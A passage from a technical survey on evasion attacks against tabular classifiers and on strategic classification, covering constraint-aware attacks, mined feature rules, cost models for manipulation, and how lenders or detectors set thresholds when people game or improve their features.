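PGD fooled the network every time on all three datasets, but nearly always with invalid records. PGD and CPGD both used a radius of 100 on standardized features, far more than any real record would vary, which probably contributed to their low scores. CaFA's lead over MOEVA is therefore more informative than its lead over either of them.

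### Whether constraints protect the model

In 2021, Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues argued that constraints make models more robust. They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant to learn rules from phishing data, and at most 60.0% of their attacks both obeyed the rules and fooled the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same type of rule on the same data and reached 87.6%. Even ordinary PGD reached 67.1% once they tuned its settings and repaired its output. The low success rate in the earlier study was therefore due in large part to weak attacks.

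Constraints can still make attacks less successful. On the bank data, CaFA's success fell from about 78% to about 30% when the team replaced a poor set of mined rules with a much better one. Valiant's rules on that data were numerous but so permissive that attackers could satisfy them easily. How much protection constraints give depends on which rules actually restrict the attacker and on whether the model relies on the features left free.

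### When the mined rules are wrong

Mined rules can reject records that could exist, in which case the test misses real attacks and the model looks safer than it is. They can also accept impossible records, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both errors. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy all the mined rules. To measure soundness, they take genuine records that satisfy the mined rules, change them to break a rule known to hold, and count how many of the changed records violate the mined rules.

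| Rules for the bank data | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant's method, 51,000 rules | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, 100 rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, 5,000 rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100.0% |

Adding rules catches more impossible records but also rejects more genuine ones. CaFA uses the set of 5,000 rules, which has the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two measures. This set still rejects 11.7% of genuine records, so part of the fall in attack success on the bank data may come from rules that exclude clients who could exist.

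The soundness test also needs a list of rules known to be true, and the bank data had only four. One is that students are single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 can exist. A rule mined from data describes what was common in the past, but an attacker may be able to do something uncommon.

A small trial with real web pages gives more direct evidence. The team tried to edit 11 phishing pages by hand to match the altered features. At best, they could build a working page that fooled the detector in six cases. Using the mined rules didn't improve on this. The rules included simple facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not subtler relations between the shares of different kinds of links.

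Changing fewer features helped more. On the phishing data, the outer loop raised the feasible success rate from 19.3% to 47.4% before the mined rules were used. The original record satisfies the real constraints, so changing fewer of its features leaves fewer ways to break them. A low l0 size (the number of features changed) therefore seems to be a useful rough guide to feasibility when nobody knows all the constraints.

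### How researchers test models in 2026

FraudBench measures how much the handling of constraints affects the results. Zeng and colleagues ran the same gradient attack with the same radius in several ways and counted the valid records that changed a neural network's prediction. The figures are averages over three runs:

| How the test handles constraints | Loans | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Simulated card payments |
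|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair it and keep fixed features fixed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack makes the loan model look almost perfectly safe, because the attack rarely produces a valid record by accident. An attack that keeps the payment formula true succeeds hundreds of times as often. Fixing the features outside the borrower's control raises the success rate further, probably because the attack no longer breaks rules that involve them. For online payments, the same restriction removes almost all the successful attacks, which suggests that the model relies mainly on features that fraudsters can't change.

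The loan figure counts changes in both directions, so some of these attacks may turn an approval into a refusal, which few applicants would want. The test method can also affect which model ranks first. Under a black-box attack on the online payments, a neural network ranked first when the test ignored constraints, and a decision-tree model ranked first after the filtering. The benchmark didn't include its constraint-aware attack on tree models, so its results don't show which model would do better against a capable fraudster.

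In November 2026, Silva and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector. It reads a connection's state from one-hot columns, one of which should be 1 and the rest 0. An unconstrained attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 in these columns. The attack changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, compared with 42.9% when the researchers forced its output into a valid format.

The detector is vulnerable to valid changes. An attack designed for tables changed 89.2% of its predictions while keeping the categories valid. The researchers' robustness score, which discounts unrealistic attacks, was 73 out of 100 in the worst case with the unconstrained attacks but only 13 with the constrained ones. However, their validity check covers the format of categories but not relations between features.

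Some newer work treats validity as a normal part of testing. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses standard norm attacks on images but switches to CaFA for tables. Other studies still leave validity out, including some on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and classify new rows using labeled examples supplied with them.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) uses CAPGD's momentum and shrinking steps but omits its repairs, and treats all 75 or 114 features of a network connection as changeable. It usefully compares the attack with random noise of the same size. On one dataset, the attack did 35.1 percentage points more damage than noise to the model TabICL at a radius of 0.05, but only 0.6 points more at a radius of 0.50. The study claims only that the models are vulnerable in feature space, and leaves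 open whether anyone could generate network traffic with the altered features.

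## The case for modelling what the person wants

A complete list of feasible changes isn't enough to predict which one a person would choose. A loan applicant who could raise or lower their savings before applying will raise them, because they want the loan and have no interest in making the bank's model wrong. Researchers in strategic classification build this goal into the limit on feature changes.

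In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the game that most later work builds on. Their first example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it to select students, parents could buy lots of books without reading them. Institutions often keep their rules secret for this reason. But secret rules can leak, and regulators sometimes require openness, so Hardt and colleagues looked for rules that still work when everyone knows them.

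### The game and the best response

The game has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has features x, knows f, and chooses new features. The best response is

Δ(x) = the x' that maximizes f(x') − c(x, x')

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if some accepted x' has a cost below 2. A person whom f already accepts changes nothing. The value of the decision therefore sets the manipulation budget, as it did for the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

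Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to equal h(x), the right decision for the person's original features. Because Jury commits first, this is a Stackelberg game.

Hardt and colleagues solve the game efficiently for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features x has a price g(x), like the price of a household's books, and a change costs the increase in price:

c(x, x') = max{0, g(x') − g(x)}

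If two people's features are worth the same amount, each can switch to the other's at no cost, so no published rule can separate them. Jury loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features are worth at least some threshold, and an algorithm can find the best threshold by testing candidates on past cases. This assumes that people can offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another, which is more realistic for the books they own than for their exam grades. For general cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

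In a test on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the assumed difficulty of changing each feature was only roughly right.

Other researchers replace the cost function with a manipulation graph, which has an arrow from x to x' whenever a person with features x can present as x'. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, give the example of a loan applicant who holds several credit cards to improve their credit score. In the simplest version, the person follows one arrow if it leads to features that the classifier accepts, and otherwise keeps their original features.

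### Raising the threshold

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example that is easy to adapt to loans. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 will repay. Suppose a loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $100 but doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay. Applicants will move up by at most two points, because a third would bring the cost to the full value of the loan.

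If the lender sets the threshold at 50, applicants with 48 and 49 move up to 50 and get loans that they won't repay. The lender can prevent this by raising the threshold to 52, since applicants can afford to move up by at most two points. Applicants with 50 and 51 then move up to 52. An applicant with 49 would need three points, which isn't worth the money, so every decision is correct.

But the applicant with 50 has paid $200, and the one with 51 has paid $100, for loans they should have received anyway. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense as the social burden:

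social burden of f = the average, over qualified people, of the smallest c(x, x') that gets them accepted

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold that is more accurate than the ordinary one under strategic behavior also imposes a higher burden. Among the thresholds worth considering, the most accurate imposes the highest burden. The paper therefore advises institutions to weigh accuracy against burden, and often to choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

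A lender could also avoid the expense by making approval partly random. If each extra point raises the chance of approval by no more than a third, it is worth at most $100, and nobody gains by buying it. Braverman and Garg prove that if the objective is accuracy minus qualified people's spending, nobody changes their features under the best random rule. Such a rule is hard to maintain because, once nobody is changing their features, the lender would do better to return to a strict threshold of 50. The law may also require the same decision for identical applicants.

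The calculation also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. An applicant with 50 who doesn't know that the threshold is 52 will stay at 50, and the lender will turn away a good borrower. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually as people learn how the classifier works. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the perfectly rational applicant with a more realistic model of behavior.

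### When some people pay more

Now suppose group A still pays $100 a point, but group B pays $300 and can't afford to change its scores at all. The same scores predict repayment in both groups, and the lender must use one threshold for everyone.

| Threshold | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Group A with 48 and 49 | Nobody |
| 51 | Group A with 49 | Group B with 50 |
| 52 | Nobody | Group B with 50 and 51 |

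Every mistake either favors group A or harms group B. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) finds the same pattern in a more general model with many features. The institution's best single classifier mistakenly admits some people from the group that can change their features more easily and mistakenly excludes some from the other group.

Hu and colleagues show that trying to help group B by paying part of its costs can leave both groups worse off. In the loan example, if most applicants belong to group B, the lender makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 50. A subsidy that lowers group B's price to $100 a point lets the lender raise the threshold to 52 without making any mistakes. Only the lender gains from this, because group A's applicants with scores of 48 or 49 lose their loans, and applicants in both groups with 50 or 51 have to pay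 for approval that used to be free.

Milli and colleagues calculate how unequal the burden is. If qualified people in the two groups have the same features but group B pays κ times as much for every change, then

group B's burden − group A's burden = (κ − 1) × group A's burden

Here κ is 3, so the gap is twice group A's burden. It grows whenever the lender raises the threshold. The groups can also differ in their scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold widened the gap in burden at every assumed price per point they tried.

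Their proofs reduce each person to one number, the probability of repayment. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar side effect with more complex models. Training these models to resist strategic behavior caused them to reject some people who might otherwise have changed nothing. Those people now have to manipulate their features or accept the wrong decision.

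### Changes that help the classifier

Hardt and colleagues rejected zero-sum games because both sides often want the same result. When a good college admits a good student, both benefit. In the loan example, when the applicants with 50 and 51 move up to 52, they correct decisions that the lender would otherwise get wrong.

The main difference from adversarial robustness is that qualified and unqualified applicants both push their scores up, so the lender can compensate by raising the threshold. An adversary who wants errors would push unqualified applicants up and qualified ones down. Suppose applicants who start with a score of 50 or more are qualified, and the adversary can move every score by up to two points. A threshold of 50 would misclassify applicants who start at 48, 49, 50 and 51. A threshold of 52 would misclassify those who start at 50 to 53, and no other threshold gets fewer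 than four scores wrong. If the applicants themselves raise their scores by up to two points, a threshold of 52 can classify them all correctly.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, put both kinds of behavior into one formula:

Δ(x, z) = the x' that maximizes 1[f(x') = z] − ½ c(x, x')

The first term is 1 if the classifier gives the answer z that the person wants, and 0 otherwise. The factor of ½ keeps the maximum worthwhile cost at 2. With y as the right answer, three choices of z cover the main cases:

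| What the person wants | z | Change by a qualified person | Change by an unqualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | +1 | Helps the classifier | Hurts it |
| An error | −y | Hurts it | Hurts it |
| The right answer | y | Helps it | Helps it |

The last row describes services such as recommendations, where a shopper adjusts their profile to get better suggestions. Because people don't always know the right answer, Levanon and Rosenfeld also let z be a guess that is sometimes wrong. They call incentives aligned if some classifier does at least as well on the changed inputs as the best possible classifier does on the unchanged ones.

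Training on the changed inputs sounds like the natural way to prepare for this behavior, but it works badly with the usual loss for linear classifiers. That loss rewards a model for keeping cases well away from the boundary between the two answers. People who pay for each change stop as soon as they cross the boundary, so everyone who moves ends up right beside it. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead start from the original features and allow for the furthest that the person would go. If the cost is straight-line distance and the classifier has weights w, their loss is

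max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2z‖w‖)}

2z‖w‖ is the most that a person can shift the score toward the answer they want. When z = −y, the formula gives the worst loss within an l2 radius of 2, so for linear classifiers the norm-bounded adversary is one case of the strategic model.

They tested aligned incentives on real ratings of 300 coats by 290 shoppers, with simulated changes to the shoppers' profiles. When each shopper could draw on 24 past ratings, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over the standard loss.

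### Training against opponents with particular goals

Ehrenberg and colleagues apply this idea to images, where an opponent may want only some of the possible errors. For instance, someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only".

They describe an opponent by a utility u(y, ŷ), which is 1 if the opponent benefits when the model answers ŷ and the right answer is y, and 0 otherwise. The usual adversary is an opponent whose utility is the model's loss. A defender who isn't sure what the opponent wants can list a set U of plausible utilities and train against the worst of them:

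minimize over f: the maximum over u in U of the average of loss(f(x + δᵤ), y)

Here δᵤ is the allowed change that most benefits an opponent with utility u. The objective reduces to adversarial training when U contains every possible utility, and to ordinary training when U contains only the utility of an opponent who wants nothing. Ehrenberg and colleagues kept the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so their opponents can make the same changes as the usual adversary but have different goals.

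A network with adversarial training had these results, compared with 93.1% on unaltered images for an ordinary network:

| Opponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| One useful wrong answer for each class | 69.9% on average |
| Three useful wrong answers for each class | 58.5% on average |
| Any wrong answer is useful | 45.5% |

How much an opponent lowers accuracy depends on more than the number of useful answers it has. Accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% against opponents with only one, and the hardest of these lowered accuracy more than some opponents with three.

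Training against an opponent with the right goals raised accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points over adversarial training when each class had one wrong answer that was useful to the opponent. When many wrong answers were useful, the gain was about 3 points. The results also depended on the kind of error the opponent wanted. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so an opponent might want errors within a category (dog to cat) or across categories (dog to truck).

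| Opponent the defender expects | Unaltered images | Against that opponent | Adversarial training against that opponent | Against an opponent who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known useful answer per class | 90.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Any error within the category | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| Any error across categories | 85.1% | 73.4% | 67.4% | 33.4% |

Knowing that an opponent wants errors within a category helps less, probably because adversarial attacks already tend to make a model mistake one animal for another, and adversarial training prepares the model for such errors.

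The last column shows how much accuracy a defender can lose by guessing the opponent's goal wrong. Adversarial training keeps 45.5% accuracy against an opponent who wants any error, and all three specialized networks do worse. The loss can be larger if the opponent knows what the defender expected. In a test on another type of network, the defender prepared for errors across categories, and the opponent aimed only for errors within them. Accuracy fell to 23.8%, compared with 46.4% after adversarial training.

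A defender unsure of the opponent can train partly against others chosen at random. This reduced the damage from a wrong guess, but it still protected the network less than adversarial training did against the worst opponent with one useful answer per class.

Ehrenberg and colleagues specified these goals themselves rather than observing real attackers, so the experiments measure the value of knowing an opponent's goal but not how often defenders would guess it correctly. Guessing is much safer in lending or spam filtering than in ten-class image classification, since almost all applicants want approval and almost all spammers want their messages to get through.

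### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the person's original features, so their model, like the one behind budgets measured in money, does not account for applicants who actually become able to repay. This makes sense when someone buys books and leaves them unread, but many people respond to a rule by becoming better qualified.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two responses by their effect on the true outcome:

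improvement = the average true outcome after people respond to f − the average true outcome before

A classifier encourages improvement if the changes people make in response to it improve the outcome it is meant to predict. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. Suppose a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants who add contributions to get hired won't become better at the job. Past data may look the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated either way.

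Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, because a designer who could reliably build such classifiers could use the results to identify those causal relationships.

A feature that merely results from skill can also encourage improvement, so preventing gaming doesn't necessarily require using only features that cause the outcome. Suppose the company hires on the basis of a coding test, which measures skill without creating it. If learning to program makes it easier to raise the test score, applicants may learn to program and become better engineers. Whether a rule encourages gaming therefore depends on how hard the features are to change, as well as on whether they cause the outcome.

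Causal features have another advantage when the lender doesn't know how much applicants can change their features. In the earlier example, a threshold of 52 works only if applicants can move exactly two points. If they could move three, applicants with 49 would get loans and default. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a classifier based on causal features can avoid this problem.

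Suppose that borrowers repay if their income plus any help from their family, in thousands of dollars, is at least 60. The lender can't see the family's help, which is either 0 or 10. Nobody with an income below 50 repays, everyone with at least 60 does, and in between, repayment depends on the family's help. The lender requires an income of 60. If applicants can raise their income by 10, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 reaches 60 and repays. Anyone who still falls short started below 50 and would have defaulted. The lender therefore makes no mistakes, and the same is true if applicants can raise their income by 15 or 30.

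If applicants can raise their income by only 5, however, the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 52 and family help who would have repaid. The proof requires that the range of uncertainty be limited and that everyone in it have enough money or effort to move out of it. When chance also affects repayment, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result. The expected loss of a classifier trained only on causal features stays below a fixed limit however people respond, but there is no such limit for a classifier that also uses features like education. Education may predict repayment only because both depend on family background. The causal classifier ignores the information in those other features, so it can be less accurate if people change little.

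Real improvement also alters the conclusion about who pays for a stricter rule. Milli and colleagues assumed that changing one's features never affects the outcome. Góis and colleagues find that applicants still lose in the short term when a lender starts to anticipate their behavior, because fewer of them qualify. In the long term they may gain, since a borrower who games the rule and then defaults is also worse off. On average, applicants benefit if

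loss from a default > (average extra cost + value of approval × share who lose approval) / (share who improve instead of gaming + share who avoid a loan they would default on)

Suppose the stricter rule costs applicants an extra $20 on average and approval is worth $300. One applicant in ten is no longer approved for a loan they would have defaulted on, and another one in ten now improves and repays instead of gaming the rule. The right-hand side is (20 + 0.1 × 300) / 0.2 = 250, so applicants gain overall if a default costs the borrower more than $250.

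Góis and colleagues tested their results mainly on simulated data with two features, where raising the causal feature always improved the outcome. Real applicants may have no practical way to raise their income, and a lender may wrongly believe that a feature is causal. It is also unclear how far ideas from adversarial robustness apply when people actually improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that researchers have connected adversarial learning with strategic classification, but lists a similar connection for learning with improvement as an open question.

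## How prices are set, and what happens when they are wrong

A bank that trains its detector against a fraudster with a limited budget needs to know what each change costs the fraudster, and a lender that raises its threshold needs to know what an extra point costs an applicant. Researchers who prefer norms object that these prices are usually unknown, and most published prices are partly guesswork. But using a norm also means assuming prices, usually the same for every feature. Both approaches therefore rest on assumptions, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong price does.

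### What each cost model assumes

Prices add up if changing two features costs the sum of what each change would cost alone.

| Cost model | What it assumes | Do prices add up across features? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Every change costs the same, however large | Yes |
| Weighted sum | Each feature has one fixed price per unit | Yes |
| Price per value change | Each pair of old and new values has its own price | Yes |
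| Different prices up and down | Raising a feature and lowering it have separate prices per unit | Yes |
| Separate limits per feature | Each feature can move anywhere within its own range | No, because there is no shared budget |
| Weights from importance | Changes to features that matter more, or that people check more often, cost more | Only if the underlying norm is a sum, such as l1 |
| Quadratic effort | Each further unit of effort on a feature costs more than the last | Yes, but spreading effort is cheaper than concentrating it |
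| Cost matrix | Changing one feature can make another cheaper or more expensive to change | No |
| Reachability only | A person either can or can't present as x' | There are no prices to add |

The cost model affects which changes a defender expects. Suppose an applicant needs 4 more points, and one unit of effort on either of two features adds 1 point. With a weighted sum at a price of 1 per unit, the total cost is 4 however the applicant divides the effort. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) instead uses a quadratic cost, ½(e₁² + e₂²), where e₁ and e₂ are the units of effort on each feature. Putting 4 units into one feature costs 8, but putting 2 units into each costs 4. A defender who assumes a quadratic cost therefore expects people to spread their changes across features. Under a weighted sum, people put all their effort into the feature that yields the most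 points per unit of cost, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes for its own version of that cost.

A cost matrix can represent savings from making two changes together. For two features that change by v₁ and v₂, the straight-line version is

cost = √(s₁v₁² + 2t·v₁v₂ + s₂v₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ set the separate prices and t links them. If s₁ = s₂ = 1 and t = −0.5, raising both features by one unit costs 1, the same as raising either alone. This could describe a tutoring course that improves a student's reading and mathematics scores together. With t = 0, both changes cost 1.41. But two changes can never cost more than the sum of their separate prices in this formula, so it can't describe edits that each look innocent alone and arouse suspicion together.

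### Where the prices come from

Stolen cards and email accounts have market prices, which is why the fraud studies could measure costs in dollars. Few researchers collect such prices. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses but not working time.

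Market prices can also change because of the classifier. When American colleges stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's prices but only a range for next year's, which depend on the weights it chooses now. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, a college that accounted for this effect lost some accuracy in the first year but had a lower total loss over two years, partly because it steered later prices so that applicants gamed the admission rule less.

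When there is no market, experts can still rank changes by difficulty. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for a detector of spam links on Twitter. They rated the cost of increasing and of decreasing each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, a spammer can easily post fewer tweets, but posting many more attracts attention, so the researchers rated the decrease negligible and the increase medium. Spam links often pass through servers in several countries. Shortening that route is expensive because the spammer would need servers close together, while lengthening it costs almost nothing.

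Each cost category then sets a limit on how far a feature can move. In one of the 19 versions, the limits were 12% of the feature's range for negligible cost, 6% for low, 3% for medium and zero for high.

A decision tree sorts inputs by comparing features with thresholds. For each possible threshold, the training program finds the examples that an attacker could push across it and assigns each one to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold whose split still works best. In an illustration with six examples, the best ordinary split is 100% accurate without an attack but 66.6% accurate under one, while a more robust split is 83.3% accurate in both cases.

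The training set had about 296,000 tweets and the test set had about 127,000. The last column below shows the average minimum cost of a successful attack, using weights of 1, 2 and 4 for the first three categories and excluding high-cost changes.

| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate tweets flagged | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| l-infinity radius 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
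| l-infinity radius 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| l-infinity radius 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Expert limits, up to 12% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Expert limits, up to 32% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

Attacking the model trained with the expert limits cost 10.6 times as much as attacking the ordinarily trained model. It also cost about a third more than attacking the norm-trained model of nearly equal accuracy, which flagged more legitimate tweets. The models trained with the two wider norm limits cost even more to attack, but they raised more false alarms.

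Better prices may not explain the whole difference, because Chen and colleagues trained the norm-based models with an older algorithm. When they gave both algorithms the same norm on four other datasets, their own algorithm increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by an average of 25% over the older one. The comparison also measures attacks with the experts' price ratios. By plain l1 distance, the two models with about 96.5% accuracy were almost equally hard to evade, at 0.043 for the expert limits and 0.046 for the norm. The advantage of expert limits therefore holds only if the experts ranked the features correctly.

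Automatic rules avoid this work. CaFA, for instance, scales each numerical change by the feature's range. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe another study in which the norm reflects how likely a person is to inspect a feature. Both rules are easy to apply to a new table, but a feature that has a wide range or is unlikely to be inspected can still be expensive to change.

A newer way to set prices is to use a language model. *T-LARA* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, describes a system in which a language model searches the web and reasons about what each feature would cost to alter. A second component uses those prices to write altered records that obey the data's constraints, and a third critiques the records so that the second can improve them. The system works with any type of classifier because it doesn't need gradients. The thesis concludes that such models could greatly reduce the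 expert labor in security audits. But the system uses the proposed prices to design its attacks, so a wrong price could make an expensive attack look cheap. Somebody would still have to compare the prices with what attackers pay.

### When a low estimate is safe

A defender who only wants security can use estimated prices, as long as no estimate exceeds the true cost, because the defender then prepares for every change within a real attacker's budget. The same is true of the relaxed costs used to train fraud detectors.

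Underestimating a price, however, can reduce accuracy without improving security. The three-feature detector from the first section flags inputs when a + 2b + 3c is at least 4, and an attacker with $3 can afford to switch off only a, leaving a score of 5. Suppose the defender wrongly thinks that b costs $2 instead of $4. Switching off a and b now seems to cost $3 and would lower the score to 3, so the defender lowers the threshold to 3. The lower threshold catches no additional attacks from this attacker, but it flags every legitimate input that has only c switched on. If the defender instead thinks that b costs $6, an attacker with $5 can evade the detector by switching off a and b, which the defender thought would cost $7.

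A low cost estimate can even reduce security in practice, because training against an attacker assumed to be very strong may produce a worse model. In the Twitter experiment, widening the largest expert limit from 12% to 32% lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and also cut the attacker's cost by about two thirds. Low estimates guarantee security only if the model withstands every change they place within the attacker's budget.

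### When a small error ruins the decision

The argument for low estimates fails in strategic classification because the institution also needs some people to succeed in changing their features. In the loan example, approval is worth $300, applicants with scores of at least 50 repay, and each extra point costs $100. A threshold of 52 makes every decision correct, because applicants will buy two points but not three.

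Suppose that half of the applicants score 49 and half score 50, and that a point really costs $99. Three points now cost $297, so the applicants with 49 also reach 52, and half of all decisions are wrong. If the lender knew the true price, it could set the threshold at 53 and get every decision right. But if the lender assumes $99 and the price is really $100, the applicants with 50 can't profitably reach 53, so a $1 error in this direction also makes half of the decisions wrong.

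*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves a general version for linear classifiers. In its setting, an institution has to commit to one classifier and can't learn from earlier attempts, as might happen with financial regulation. For any two cost functions with different cost matrices, and any error rate up to one half, there is a population for which each cost function has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under the first cost function has that error rate under the second.

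The theorem holds because people near the boundary decide how accurate the classifier is, and how far they can move depends on the prices. With straight-line cost and a separate price pᵢ for each feature, the most that a person can raise their score is

u* · √((β₁/p₁)² + (β₂/p₂)² + … + (βₙ/pₙ)²)

where βᵢ is the classifier's weight on feature i and u* is the most the person is willing to spend. A perfect classifier has to allow for exactly this much movement if qualified and unqualified people start close together. The proof chooses a population in which they do, so that any error about the movement puts many people on the wrong side. Prices appear in the denominator, which makes errors about cheap features the most harmful. If a feature costs $1 instead of the assumed $2, its term is four times as large, but the same $1 error on a price of $100 changes the term by only about 2%.

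Real populations are rarely so awkward. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also consider two equally common groups whose features follow bell curves of the same width σ, with centers at distance m on either side of the midpoint. If a wrong price leads the institution to misplace the boundary by ε, the extra error is

Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = 2 and σ = 1, the correct boundary gives 97.7% accuracy. Misplacing it by 1 adds 5.7 percentage points of error, and misplacing it by 2 adds 22.7. Here a small mistake does little damage, but with many features, small errors in each price can add up to a large ε.

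*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) concludes, more reassuringly, that small changes to a manipulation graph have little effect on what an institution learns. The results probably don't conflict, because they measure the size of a change differently. In the loan example, lowering the price by only $1 greatly changes what people can do, because it gives half of the applicants a new option.

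Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to plan for a set C of plausible costs instead of one:

minimize over classifiers: the maximum over c in C of the average loss when people respond under c

They give an efficient algorithm for this. For a fixed classifier, the cost matrix affects the outcome only through how far people can raise their scores, so the algorithm can search over that single number instead of every possible matrix. The guarantee requires the true cost to be in C, and a wider set makes the classifier more cautious. The method also can't perform well in every case. If all the applicants score 49 or 50 and the price might be either $99 or $100, every fixed threshold gets half of the decisions wrong at one price or the other.

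### Learning people's limits from mistakes

An institution that makes many decisions can sometimes learn what people are able to do. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies an institution that decides about one person at a time and then learns whether that person was qualified. Each person can move their features up to a personal distance r, which the institution never sees. In effect, the institution knows how hard different changes are relative to each other, but not anyone's budget. The institution has a list of candidate rules, one of which would never make a mistake.

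Their algorithm, Strategic Halving, works like this for each person:

1. For every rule still on the list, measure how far the person's original features are from the nearest features that the rule accepts.
2. Use the rule with the median distance.
3. If this rule rejects a qualified person, discard every rule at the same distance or further away. If it accepts an unqualified person, discard every rule at the same distance or closer.

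Define a rule's distance as how far a qualified applicant must move to be accepted by it. Suppose the chosen rule's distance is 5 and the applicant fails to move that far. The applicant's limit must be below 5. The perfect rule would have accepted this applicant, so its distance must also be below 5, and every rule with a distance of 5 or more is wrong. Because the algorithm chose the rule with the median distance, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates. With 1,024 candidate rules, the institution makes at most 10 mistakes.

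This works only if the institution sees the original features before it chooses a rule, as a teacher might know a student's ability before setting an essay that the student could write with ChatGPT. If it sees them only afterwards, some sequences of people force it to make many mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 positions around a center, and each candidate rule accepts exactly one of them. Whenever the institution accepts a position, the next person is an unqualified one already there, and the mistake eliminates only one rule, so the institution makes 1,023 mistakes. Choosing rules at random doesn't prevent this in the worst case, though the mistakes take far longer to accumulate. If people instead arrive at random from a fixed population, a randomized method can learn a good rule from a number of cases that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

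It is also essential that everyone shares the same distance. Shao and colleagues prove that when people differ in which changes they can make, and not only in how far they can go, the worst-case number of mistakes is roughly proportional to the number of rules, even if the institution sees the original features first. Not knowing people's budgets is therefore much less harmful to an institution than not knowing their relative prices.

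Other researchers assume only that the true manipulation graph belongs to a known collection. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) gives nearly tight bounds on how much data an institution needs in this case. In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024), the algorithm runs a copy of each learner for every possible graph. Ahmadi and colleagues also allow the assumed graph to contain false arrows, provided it includes all the true ones. Their bounds on mistakes grow with the largest number of arrows at any point, so adding many arrows as a precaution would probably weaken the guarantee.

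### How attackers and applicants behave

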